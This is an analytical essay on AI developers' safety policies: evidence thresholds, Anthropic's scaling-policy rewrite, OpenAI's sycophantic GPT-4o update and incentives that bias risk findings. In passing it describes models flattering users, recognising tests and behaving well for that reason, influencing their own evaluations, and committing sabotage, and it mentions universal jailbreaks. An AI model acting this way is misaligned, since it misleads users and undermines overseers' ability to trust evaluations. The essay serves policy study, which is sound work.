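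People leave the "cannot rule out" row vague more often than any other, and the tester's case depends on it. Her interval ran from about 1.3% to 3.1%, so the model fails if the threshold is 1% and passes if it is 5%. If the threshold is 2.5%, the measured rate is below it but the true rate may well be above it, so the default applies. If she runs more tasks and the rate stays at 2%, the top of the interval falls just below 2.5% after about 4,000 tasks, and the company can release the model under its own rule.

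If the company had instead looked only at the measured rate, a model that misbehaves in 5% of tasks would pass a 50-task test more than a quarter of the time, because one incident in 50 is only 2%. A team in a hurry would therefore be better off testing less. A rule based on the interval gives the team a reason to test more, because a short test can't clear the model.

The middle column is less exact than Anthropic's policy of 2023. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required its staff to make a case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also began testing every six months instead of every three, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly, and it dropped the sixfold margin because the science couldn't support a precise figure. These reasons are respectable, and the new default was cautious, but an outsider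 can check whether a company ran a named test on time far more easily than whether it interpreted "significantly" fairly when judging the results.

A public rule may also include an exception. Anthropic reserved the right to require weaker safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act. METR had suggested a similar clause in 2023 so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind careless ones. Such a clause makes the rule easier for a company to accept, but it also makes a competitor's conduct a reason to relax safeguards, and companies can nearly always find a competitor whose conduct worries them.

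### How medical trials decide when to stop

Medicine has the best-developed rules for acting on evidence that is still coming in. In a typical trial, doctors give some patients a new drug and others the existing treatment, and the results accumulate for months or years. If the drug is saving lives, it would be wrong to keep it from the other patients until the planned end, so the organisers want to look at the data early.

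Each time researchers look at a trial's results, they risk mistaking chance variation for a real effect. By the usual convention, they declare a difference when the result is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a result). With one look at the end, a drug that makes no difference will pass this threshold 5% of the time. If the researchers take five unplanned looks at equal intervals and stop the first time the result passes 1.96, they will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time. The risk rises less than fivefold because each look includes all the earlier patients.

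O'Brien and Fleming (1979), in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials*, proposed a bar that starts very high and comes down. With K planned looks, the bar at look k is

C × √(K / k) standard errors,

where C keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial at 5%. For five looks C is about 2.04, which gives these bars.

| Look | Share of the data | Bar, in standard errors | How often chance alone passes this bar |
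|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

The early thresholds are high because early results come from few patients, so a drug can look effective by chance. Stopping a trial on such a result also exaggerates how well the drug works and prevents researchers from collecting later data on slow side effects. Keeping the option to stop early raises the final threshold only slightly, from 1.96 to 2.04. Many trials set a lower threshold for stopping because of harm, since researchers shouldn't need overwhelming proof that a drug is killing people before they stop giving it.

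In large trials, an independent committee usually sees the results for each group while the doctors and the company paying for the trial do not. Doctors who knew that the new drug was ahead might stop enrolling patients or choose them differently, which would spoil the comparison. The company does not see the results because it has money at stake. The committee usually gives advice rather than orders, but a company that ignored it would have to explain why to the regulator.

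AI developers can likewise fix the number of test runs and the pass mark before the first run. The worked example above used a test that fails 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Assuming that runs are independent, a team that may run this test five times and count the best result will pass 67% of unsafe models. If one failure in five runs is enough to stop the launch, the team will hold up 41% of safe models. METR worried in 2023 that developers might not be able to build tests that catch real warning signs without constant false alarms, and unplanned repetition makes this harder under either rule.

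### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Unlike a drug, a model in training gets stronger between looks, so five tests of five saved copies measure five different things. The O'Brien–Fleming figures therefore don't apply to those tests, though they could apply to five looks at one finished model.

A standard error also covers only the uncertainty from which tasks the tester happened to sample. In AI testing, the larger uncertainty is often whether the tester got the model to do its best, or whether the model recognised the test and behaved well for that reason. Running 100,000 tasks instead of 1,000 makes the standard error ten times smaller but reduces neither of these uncertainties. A better prompt or a new tool can also make a model more capable months after it passed. Anthropic's thresholds allow for foreseeable improvements of this kind, but nobody can estimate their size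 very well.

The most important difference is the burden of proof. Researchers in a drug trial start by assuming that the drug does nothing, and they need strong evidence to conclude otherwise. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a company starts by assuming that the model may be dangerous. It should not require 4.56 standard errors of proof before pausing an early training run, because an early pause does little harm. It should demand overwhelming evidence before cutting the tests short and declaring the model safe, which is the step that corresponds to stopping a trial early.

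### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

The clearest case of a trigger that worked came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards even though it had not found that the model crossed the weapons threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic could therefore no longer rule out that the model needed the stronger safeguards. It also said that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. If the rule had required proof, Anthropic would have released the model without these safeguards before settling the question.

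When the test results were unclear, Anthropic could switch to the higher standard without stopping the launch because it had prepared the safeguards early. After launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to prepare them for its next frontier model whether or not tests showed they were necessary. It wanted them ready before it needed them, and it expected the first version to need repairs. Anthropic also said that it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model did not need them, which makes it easier to act on weak evidence. More than nine months later it still lacked convincing evidence either way, and this uncertainty helped to prompt the 2026 rewrite of the policy.

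The rule forced the company to do a lot of work. The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only on biological weapons. They were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get round a model's refusals. Building the classifiers was a research problem, but deploying them involved much of the company. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate work the classifiers blocked and decide who should get an exemption. Partners who sell access to the model had to run the same classifiers.

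Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, believes that the company's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without a rule of this kind. Busy people in different departments had a publicly declared goal that their managers supported, and anyone who endangered it could expect an argument. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. This is one insider's judgement, and there is no comparable company to check it against, but he is assessing a design that he promoted and has since changed.

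Karnofsky's verdict on security is more mixed. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. One limits how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so that stealing files that large would take long enough to be noticed. Another requires a second person's approval before an employee can reach the weights. The policy included an estimate that such security would need 5–10% of all staff, and Anthropic reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles. Karnofsky welcomes the extra staff and effort but suspects that the focus on weights drew attention away from routine security work that protects against many more kinds of attack.

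He also describes confusion among employees about how much security the policy required. Some thought that even a skilled colleague with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks the company would probably have met without the limits on outgoing data. The policy's wording, "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", fits both readings. Even when a policy is clear about when to act, a company can waste effort if the policy is unclear about what will count as enough.

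Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before it had to meet it. The change log in its policy shows that on 14 May 2025 the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard, where it had previously named only the most sophisticated ones working for a state. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the company announced the new safeguards on 22 May. Anthropic argued that models at this level don't warrant protection against such people, which may be correct, and it published the change as its rules required. The problem is that a company could loosen its own rule eight days before the rule applied. If changes had applied only from the next model onwards, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or admit that it had missed it.

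### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A month earlier, OpenAI had made the opposite kind of mistake by having no trigger for sycophancy, the fault that mattered. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

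OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened. Before a launch, staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. They also ran safety tests, which could block the launch but mostly concerned malicious users. Experts talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one.

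The automated tests looked good and users liked the model. Some experts said that it "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems, but none of the launch tests measured it. The managers had no launch rule for weighing the experts' unease against the favourable results. They launched the model, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

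The favourable results of OpenAI's user trials were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the update, and it thinks this may have helped make the model too agreeable. The trials also used such ratings as one of their measures. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not the approval is deserved.

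By Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. The repair was quick because the company still had the earlier version, but it couldn't undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, sympathized with the managers. Odd models are common during development, and people who study one for long enough can persuade themselves that it is good or bad. If every vague complaint could stop a launch, testers would stop many good models, and managers would soon learn to ignore the complaints.

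OpenAI responded by promising to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as formal grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned an extra trial phase with volunteer users for some updates, and said it would give more weight to its experts' conversations with the model.

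This gives the testers' unease a place in the decision, but leaves open how much unease is enough to delay a launch, and whose counts. A company could ask each expert to write down, before seeing any user data, whether they would release the model. It could also set a rule in advance, for example that if two out of six say no, the launch waits a week while someone tries to build a test for the problem they describe. A test for sycophancy would not have been difficult to build, since the team could have given both versions of the model 100 bad plans and counted how many each one praised.

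## Keeping the cost of a finding from distorting the finding

A trigger ties a finding to a consequence, and the people who make the finding know the consequence in advance. The tester found 20 incidents in 1,000 long tasks, which fails her company's rule because the 95% interval reaches about 31 and the limit is 25. But some of the incidents are borderline. In one, the model used a password from a file that the user may have meant it to read. If she decides that five were misunderstandings, the count drops to 15, the top of the interval drops to just under 25, and the launch goes ahead.

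This can happen without anyone lying. If a failed test means another week of testing, she will probably judge the five incidents on their merits. If it means cancelling the year's main product, her manager will ask her to look at them again, and nobody will ask her to recheck the 980 tasks she counted as clean. She may then make a series of reasonable judgements that all favour passing.

### How a harsher rule can produce fewer warnings

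Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed costs a company D, whether or not the model is really dangerous. If the model is dangerous and the company says nothing, the loss is M. When the probability of danger is p, silence has an expected cost of p × M, so declaring is cheaper if

p > D / M.

If declaring a danger requires the company to add safeguards that cost 10, and a missed danger costs 100, the company should declare whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. If a stricter rule also requires the company to pause development, raising the cost of declaring to 70, that threshold rises to 70%.

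For a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous, under the milder rule the company spends 10 on safeguards and avoids an expected loss of 40. Under the harsher rule it declares nothing, so it neither adds safeguards nor pauses. The same happens with every model whose chance of being dangerous is between 10% and 70%.

The harsher rule also makes a clean result less informative. If every probability is equally likely beforehand, the models the company clears under the milder rule have an average 5% chance of being dangerous, compared with 35% under the harsher rule. An outsider who hears "not crossed" can't tell which rule the company applied.

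A bar of 70% may be right for deciding whether to pause, if a pause really costs that much. The problem is using the same bar to decide what to report. The formula also assumes that declaring prevents the whole loss and that the company counts all of it. A company that expects to bear only half the loss would have bars of 20% and 140%, so under the harsher rule it would never declare anything.

### The pressure at Anthropic

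Anthropic's policy before February 2026 had two thresholds with consequences of this size. CBRN-4 covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5 covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The policy gave few details of the safeguards that would follow, but people generally took it to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed attackers.

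Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained the problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published the same day as Anthropic's new version. He writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve such security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have done the company extreme damage, and he thought the public would have gained little.

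He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to call the company's safeguards adequate. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. His account of the pressure is credible because it embarrasses his employer, although it also supports the change he had spent a year arguing for. His belief that the calls were reasonable is harder to rely on, since people seldom notice when pressure sways their borderline judgements. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the same incentive and notes that it could mislead the public about the risk.

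Something Anthropic did two weeks before the rewrite suggests how to relieve the pressure. A lower threshold, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whatever it concluded about the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that day. Much of the useful work therefore no longer depended on the disputed finding. Anthropic could do this because the work was a report, and it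 couldn't have volunteered a pause of several years in the same way.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky's other reason for changing the policy was what he calls the grey zone, when a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't yet convince others that it is high. The original design assumed that a model would cross a single line, early enough for the company to stop before doing much harm and late enough for a warning to persuade governments. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine such a line, and cites the ASL-3 decision, where even a well-funded randomised trial did not settle how high the risk was.

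The grey zone is also where pressure does the most harm. If a test plainly shows that a model can design a weapon, an assessor can hardly conclude otherwise. But if three tests point one way and two the other, she can defend either answer, and the consequences of each may decide which one she gives.

A company that pauses alone in the grey zone may gain very little for its sacrifice. Karnofsky expected that in the politics of early 2026 it would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to hire and raise money. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in future, and he has a private document on the circumstances that would justify one. But he doubts that anyone can write those circumstances down as a rule, because they depend on the political situation and on who would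 believe the evidence.

This is a good argument against pausing automatically at the first doubt, but a weaker one against any commitment to stop. A company could commit to pausing later, once outsiders it named in advance find the evidence convincing. This rule would allow the company to run more risk in the meantime but would keep a duty to stop.

### What Anthropic changed

Karnofsky concluded that the old policy used one table of thresholds and safeguards for three purposes. The table was meant to set out what would make AI safe worldwide, let the public follow Anthropic's assessment of risk, and act as a forcing function, a public goal that makes a company do safety work it would otherwise put off. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, addresses each purpose separately.

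The worldwide standard became a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic published alongside its own plans. These are three of the four cases.

| If AI systems can ... | Anthropic plans to ... | Every frontier developer should show that ... |
|---|---|---|
| significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | individuals and small teams don't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the model or steal it |
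| plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | describe the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its risk reports | the systems will not do so |
| fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one | attempt ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish externally reviewed risk reports | state-backed users, thieves and malicious staff gain no significant help towards a catastrophe, and the systems are unlikely to cause one themselves |

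In the first two cases, Anthropic expects to meet the standard in the right-hand column itself, though it gives no guarantee. In the third, it says only that it expects to lead the industry. The difference between the last two columns roughly corresponds to the promise Anthropic withdrew. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

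Public assessment moved to the risk reports, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal models it judges to pose significant extra risk. Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It also has to acknowledge any significant absolute risk it thinks its models pose, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier in a risk report than in a safety case, because the writer can conclude that "the risk is moderate and rising" and still have done the job.

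The forcing function moved to a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals but doesn't promise to delay a model if it misses one. Karnofsky thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner goes faster chasing a personal best than a world record. His example of a good target was the jailbreak resistance Anthropic built for ASL-3. Preparations for the next level lacked that urgency, because staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline came late.

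Anthropic could have kept the old commitments and added the new documents. Karnofsky rejected this because teams would have had two incompatible plans, one listing what they could achieve and the other listing whatever would make the risk very low. The people writing the risk reports would also have had to keep arguing that every model was below its threshold or had all the required protections.

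By April Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals. It had launched its ambitious security projects and finished an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Both were fairly easy to achieve, so they are weak evidence about whether the roadmap can make a company do something painful.

Anthropic still has a duty to delay its most capable models in two situations: if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match them, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. Either finding would now commit it to a costly delay. A company that must slow down when it has a significant lead has a reason not to notice the lead, and because rivals seldom reveal their unreleased models, it could usually doubt that it had one. Karnofsky himself thinks these clauses have little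 effect, good or bad.

### Objections to the rewrite

Many people who had followed the policy thought that Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the company had abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When he asked what Anthropic had promised, they told him to hold it to the written thresholds. In his view, a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient. He compared such a company to a website that promises never to share private messages, then uses a clause deep in its privacy policy to change the promise and share them.

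One of the employees he quoted, Evan Hubinger, answered that he had been describing the policy as it stood at the time, and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a separate question. In response to the broader charge, Karnofsky said that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving a different impression. But he was surprised that people had offered so few specific examples of who had promised what, and he couldn't recall hearing such promises himself.

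Both men can be right about the facts, because the text allowed revision while employees spoke as though revision would never remove the central commitment. Habryka had also warned for years that Anthropic could not achieve security against state-backed attackers and would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Employees told him he didn't understand the field. His forecast supports Karnofsky's claim that the goal was unrealistic, but an unrealistic goal can also mislead people outside the company. Some people Habryka knew had based their own plans on the belief that Anthropic's weights would be safe from China. A company that wants to be able to revise its commitments can avoid this by stating beside each one who may change it and on what grounds, and by having its staff describe it in the same terms.

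Habryka was sceptical of the success story too. He believed a determined person could get round any model's protections in about ten hours, which would hardly slow down anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. He added that he had thought about this for perhaps five hours, and acknowledged that nobody had published an easy universal jailbreak and that the UK's AI Security Institute had needed many months to produce one. If he is right about the ten hours, the jailbreak goal was achievable partly because it was modest.

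Others objected that the new policy would let a company do nothing. Karnofsky concedes that the policy requires Anthropic to publish reports and roadmaps but can't ensure that they are good. He answers that outsiders can compare what companies publish, and that a careful company's report puts pressure on the others to match it. Inside a company, he thinks, the wish to avoid an embarrassing miss or a poor performance review is still a strong incentive. He also doubts that stricter wording would restrain a company whose leaders don't care about safety, because they would drop the policy as soon as it put them at any disadvantage.

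His answer is better for Anthropic than for the industry. Readers can compare companies only if more than one publishes a full report, and only if they can tell a thorough report from a long one. A commenter also pointed out that rules in Europe, California and New York require developers to have safety frameworks and follow them. If so, when a company deletes a commitment from its framework, regulators may no longer be able to enforce it, which is a loss even if the company would have broken the commitment anyway.

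The last major objection was that Karnofsky treated the lack of political support for slowing AI as a fact to which Anthropic had to adapt. Several commenters said Anthropic was partly responsible for it, since officials listen to what leading developers say is possible. One wanted Amodei to call a pause possible and desirable instead of dismissing the idea in his essays. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no support for an immediate slowdown, and less for any kind of conditional slowdown than he had once hoped. He also thought that a company near the front of a race can propose a truce more credibly than one that has dropped out. He believed the message to regulators was true: companies would not take these precautions unilaterally, and governments could not leave the matter to them.

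Later events give the critics some support. Amodei publicly asked for slower progress in September 2026, seven months after the rewrite, so he presumably thought by then that a developer's words could change what was politically possible. Karnofsky had doubted that a policy like this would make any frontier company slow down significantly by itself. OpenAI slowed Astra on preliminary signs, which counts against his view. But its training pause lasted two weeks and followed the Hugging Face break-in, so it is far from the years-long pause he had in mind.

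### Strict rules that are easy to change

Anthropic's staff had worried about unwarranted pauses well before the rewrite. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman (2024), who leads a safety research group at the company, gave his personal view of what Anthropic would have to get right. He wrote that rules that were too lax would allow unacceptable risks, while much too strict rules could force a clearly unnecessary pause that would badly damage the company and its credibility. He added that vague rules would earn less trust, and that rules with too much detail too early would commit people to pointless work.

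Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, thought an unnecessary pause unlikely, because Anthropic could amend its policy with almost no downside if everyone could see that the pause was unwarranted. He expected companies to have trouble meeting any reasonable standard of risk in the most dangerous period, and thought the important question then would be how openly they loosened their rules. He therefore preferred companies to commit to a procedure rather than to particular safeguards. A company would explain its tests in advance and tell the public whenever it departed from them.

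Greenblatt was wrong about how hard the policy would be to amend, if Karnofsky's year of effort is typical, but he was right about the result. Anthropic changed the rule before it could force a pause. The 2026 policy is close to the kind he wanted. The one large exception is that Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail, in advance, which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Without that detail, outsiders can check that a report came out on time but can't easily tell whether the company changed the test after seeing the result.

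Bowman also proposed the LeCun Test, which he named after a prominent sceptic of AI risk. If another developer adopts the policy and puts someone in charge who thinks most safety concerns are nonsense, a well-written policy should still keep that developer safe, or at least make its failure obvious. Karnofsky thinks this was never a sensible aim, because nobody understands the risks well enough to write such detailed instructions. The 2026 policy mostly drops the aim of keeping such a developer safe, but it could still make failure obvious if outside reviewers see enough to expose a careless report.

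Bowman and Greenblatt also differed about when the hardest choices would come. Bowman divided the future into three periods: before AI can do every job that a person can do remotely, while it can do those jobs but isn't far more capable than people, and after it has become far more capable. He put most of a company's work in the first period and hoped the company would have made its most important decisions before the third. If it still had major decisions to make by then, its main aim should be to hand them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them. Greenblatt thought the step into the third period was the most dangerous, and he wanted companies to plan a delay before it, perhaps of at least five years.

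The arithmetic somewhat supports deciding early. As models become more valuable, pausing costs more, so the bar for an honest finding rises along with the danger. Bowman also warned that advanced models might influence their own tests, which would make late evidence less reliable. He wanted Anthropic to prepare for a pause, because preparation could let it recover from damage to its finances and morale that would otherwise be fatal. If preparation cut the cost of declaring from 70 to 30, the bar would fall from 70% to 30% without any change to the rule.

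### Making a finding cheaper

A company can ask one group to estimate a risk and another to decide what to do about it. If the assessors put the risk at 40%, the second group decides whether that justifies a pause. The assessors then don't need to twist their estimate to get the decision they want. But they still know what their estimate may lead to, and they still work for the company. Separation also makes it easier for the deciders to dismiss a finding as the work of people who don't understand the business.

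Anthropic only partly separates assessing risk from deciding what to do about it. Its experts draft the risk report and other staff criticise it, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide both whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. They could send back an alarming draft as inadequate when their real objection is to its consequences. Recording the assessors' estimate before the executives see the report, and keeping it in the final version, would make that much easier to detect.

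A company could also graduate the consequences rather than tie every response to one threshold. It would add monitoring at a low probability of danger, restrict access at a higher one, and consider a pause only when it has evidence that these measures won't be enough. In the earlier example, the 40% model would then get its safeguards. But a company can delay stronger measures by repeatedly judging the risk to be just below the next threshold. A model may also become so much more capable between two tests that the next measure in the sequence would be too weak.

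A duty to explain is less of a burden than a duty to stop. If declaring a danger only obliges the company to publish its reasoning, at a cost of 5, the bar in the example falls to 5%. Karnofsky saw this kind of duty work after Anthropic wrote a report on its ASL-3 safeguards for the board and the public. When somebody proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to justify the change in the next update. This discouraged careless changes but still allowed sensible ones. However, a company can carry on as before if it is willing to publish a bad explanation, so the duty has little force unless the explanation is read by somebody whose opinion matters to the company.

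The remaining option is an escape clause, which keeps the company's duty to pause but lets it avoid the pause by accepting a cost that everyone can see. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) analyses this arrangement for central banks. A government appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does, but keeps the power to overrule the bank at a cost. In Lohmann's analysis, the best cost is above zero but finite. In ordinary times the government would rather accept the bank's decision than bear the cost, so the bank's promise of low inflation is credible. In an extreme crisis the bank gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

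Suppose the pause in the example accounts for 60 of the 70 and the company can avoid it by paying a public price of 25. Declaring a danger then costs the company 10 for the safeguards and 25 for the escape, so the bar is 35% instead of 70%. If the price were almost nothing, the company would declare danger readily and never pause. If it were above 60, the company would never use the clause, and the bar would go back to 70%. A higher price makes the commitment to pause more binding but weakens the incentive to report danger honestly, so no price maximizes both.

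Under METR's original version of the clause, a company that went ahead would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its development was no longer safe. Karnofsky expected that if a company had done this in the conditions of early 2026, nobody would have been alarmed or done anything, and other developers would have learned that they could discard their commitments too. If he is right, the strength of a penalty that consists only of public embarrassment depends on the public's mood. It is better to impose a burden that applies however the public reacts, such as a 30-day wait or a vote that somebody can lose.

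Anthropic's 2026 policy has a clause like this. If Anthropic wants to go ahead despite high risk across the industry, and its argument depends heavily on the risk that other companies create anyway, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The clause still lets Anthropic continue with a dangerous model, but only if it admits the danger.

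### What Anthropic has admitted so far

If the old policy was distorting Anthropic's findings, the new one should produce franker ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published with the new policy in February, rated four dangers:

- sabotage by its own models: "very low but not negligible";
- automated research that speeds up dangerous technology: "very low";
- help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon: "very low but not negligible";
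- help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon: low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

These ratings may reflect risks that really were low, or habits from the old policy that persisted after its repeal. The ratings are still more informative than "not crossed", because three of the four indicate some remaining risk or serious doubt.

Anthropic is more candid about risk in its reasoning than in its ratings. On sabotage, it wrote that serious harm would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. It also disclosed that it already used Claude Opus 4.6 in its own research, model training and security, in some cases without a human operator. Anthropic still rated the risk "very low" because it believed that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, couldn't deceive well enough to invalidate the tests, and was reliable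 only on fairly simple tasks. Readers can use these reasons to predict when the rating should rise. If a later model does long technical tasks reliably, Anthropic will need a different argument to keep the rating at "very low".

The new policy also adds a judgment that optimism can bias, because Anthropic now has to decide whether benefits justify risks. In February it argued that continued development passed a cost-benefit test "by keeping our company in position" to do useful things, so it counted its own position as a leading AI company among the means to those benefits. This may be true, but nearly any level of risk can pass if the company values its own survival highly enough. Nobody can test with 1,000 tasks whether the benefits are high, yet finding that they are is now enough to avoid a pause, which under the old policy required finding that the risk was low.

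Outside reviewers, such as METR in its review of one risk report, can check some of this reasoning. The February policy required a full external review only when a report both covered models that could dramatically speed up research and left out information an outside expert would need. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review earlier and to approve the choice of reviewer. In May it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, the danger it had been least certain about in February, and said the new wording tracked the real threat better. A reviewer could apply both wordings to the same model and see whether the result changes.

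## Choosing who decides

Even a frank finding has no effect until someone with the power to act accepts it. The tester reports the 20 incidents to the head of testing, who tells the head of product, who writes the chief executive a one-page summary recommending that the launch go ahead. The chief executive has the right to stop the launch, but she has 40 other matters to deal with that week.

### The person who knows most

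*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a chief executive's right to decide may count for little. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise their own probability by working harder. If the superior knows, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate knows, she approves the project he suggests, because his favourite will on average do her some good and a blind guess could be much worse. In that case, which has probability (1 − E) × e, she has formal authority but he has real authority.

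Suppose the chief executive is well informed about 10% of launches and the head of product about 90%. The chief executive decides the 10% she knows about. The head of product effectively decides the launches that only he is well informed about, which are 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the total. In the other 9%, neither knows enough to propose anything.

If she studied more launches, he would study fewer, because he gains less from a good proposal if she is likely to overrule it. Suppose she informs herself about half of them and his effort falls in proportion to the share she leaves to him, so that he also informs himself about half. If her own favourite is worth 100 to her and his is worth 60 on average, her expected gain rises from 58.6 to 65, not counting her extra work. If he had kept up his effort, it would have risen to 77. Similarly, a tester whose results the executives always second-guess has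 less reason to run another 3,000 tasks.

The tester lacks real authority even though she knows more about the 20 incidents than anyone. This is partly because her evidence reaches the chief executive only through the head of product. She is also asking for a delay, while the chief executive and the head of product both want a launch. Aghion and Tirole expect an uninformed superior to defer to a better-informed subordinate only if their aims are fairly close.

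Two of Aghion and Tirole's results describe the weeks before a launch quite well. An overloaded superior loses control because she has less time for each decision. Urgency has a similar effect, since the shorter the period in which a product will be worth selling, the sooner she stops checking and approves it. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't check at all. They add that a subordinate may therefore submit a project late if she would dislike it, and that a wise superior might look harder at late proposals. They don't work this out formally, but looking harder at late proposals would be a sensible rule for launch reviews.

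Taking the decision away from the product team can also discourage it from sharing information. In their analysis, a subordinate whose aims differ a lot from his superior's may keep useful information from her because she could use it to overrule him, while a subordinate she cannot overrule has no such reason. A safety committee with a veto may therefore hear less from the product team than an adviser without a veto would, unless the company gives the committee its own access to the test results.

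### Appointing someone more cautious than the company

A company can also choose a decision-maker because of her preferences. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about keeping inflation low than society does. A government that controls the money supply is tempted to allow a little more inflation for the sake of jobs. People learn to expect this, so the country gets higher inflation without the extra jobs. If people know that the banker dislikes inflation, they expect less of it.

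A promised launch date creates a similar temptation. In the earlier example, a release was worth 40 if the model was safe and −600 if it was unsafe. Long before the launch, the company should plan to release the model only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 6.25%. Once the company has promised a date, holding back loses it another 25, so with the same values it will accept a chance of up to 10.2%. If it has given the decision to someone who counts the harm as 1,000 instead of 600, her limit two weeks before the launch is 6.25%, the limit the company wanted at the start. Sales staff who know this have less reason to promise the date.

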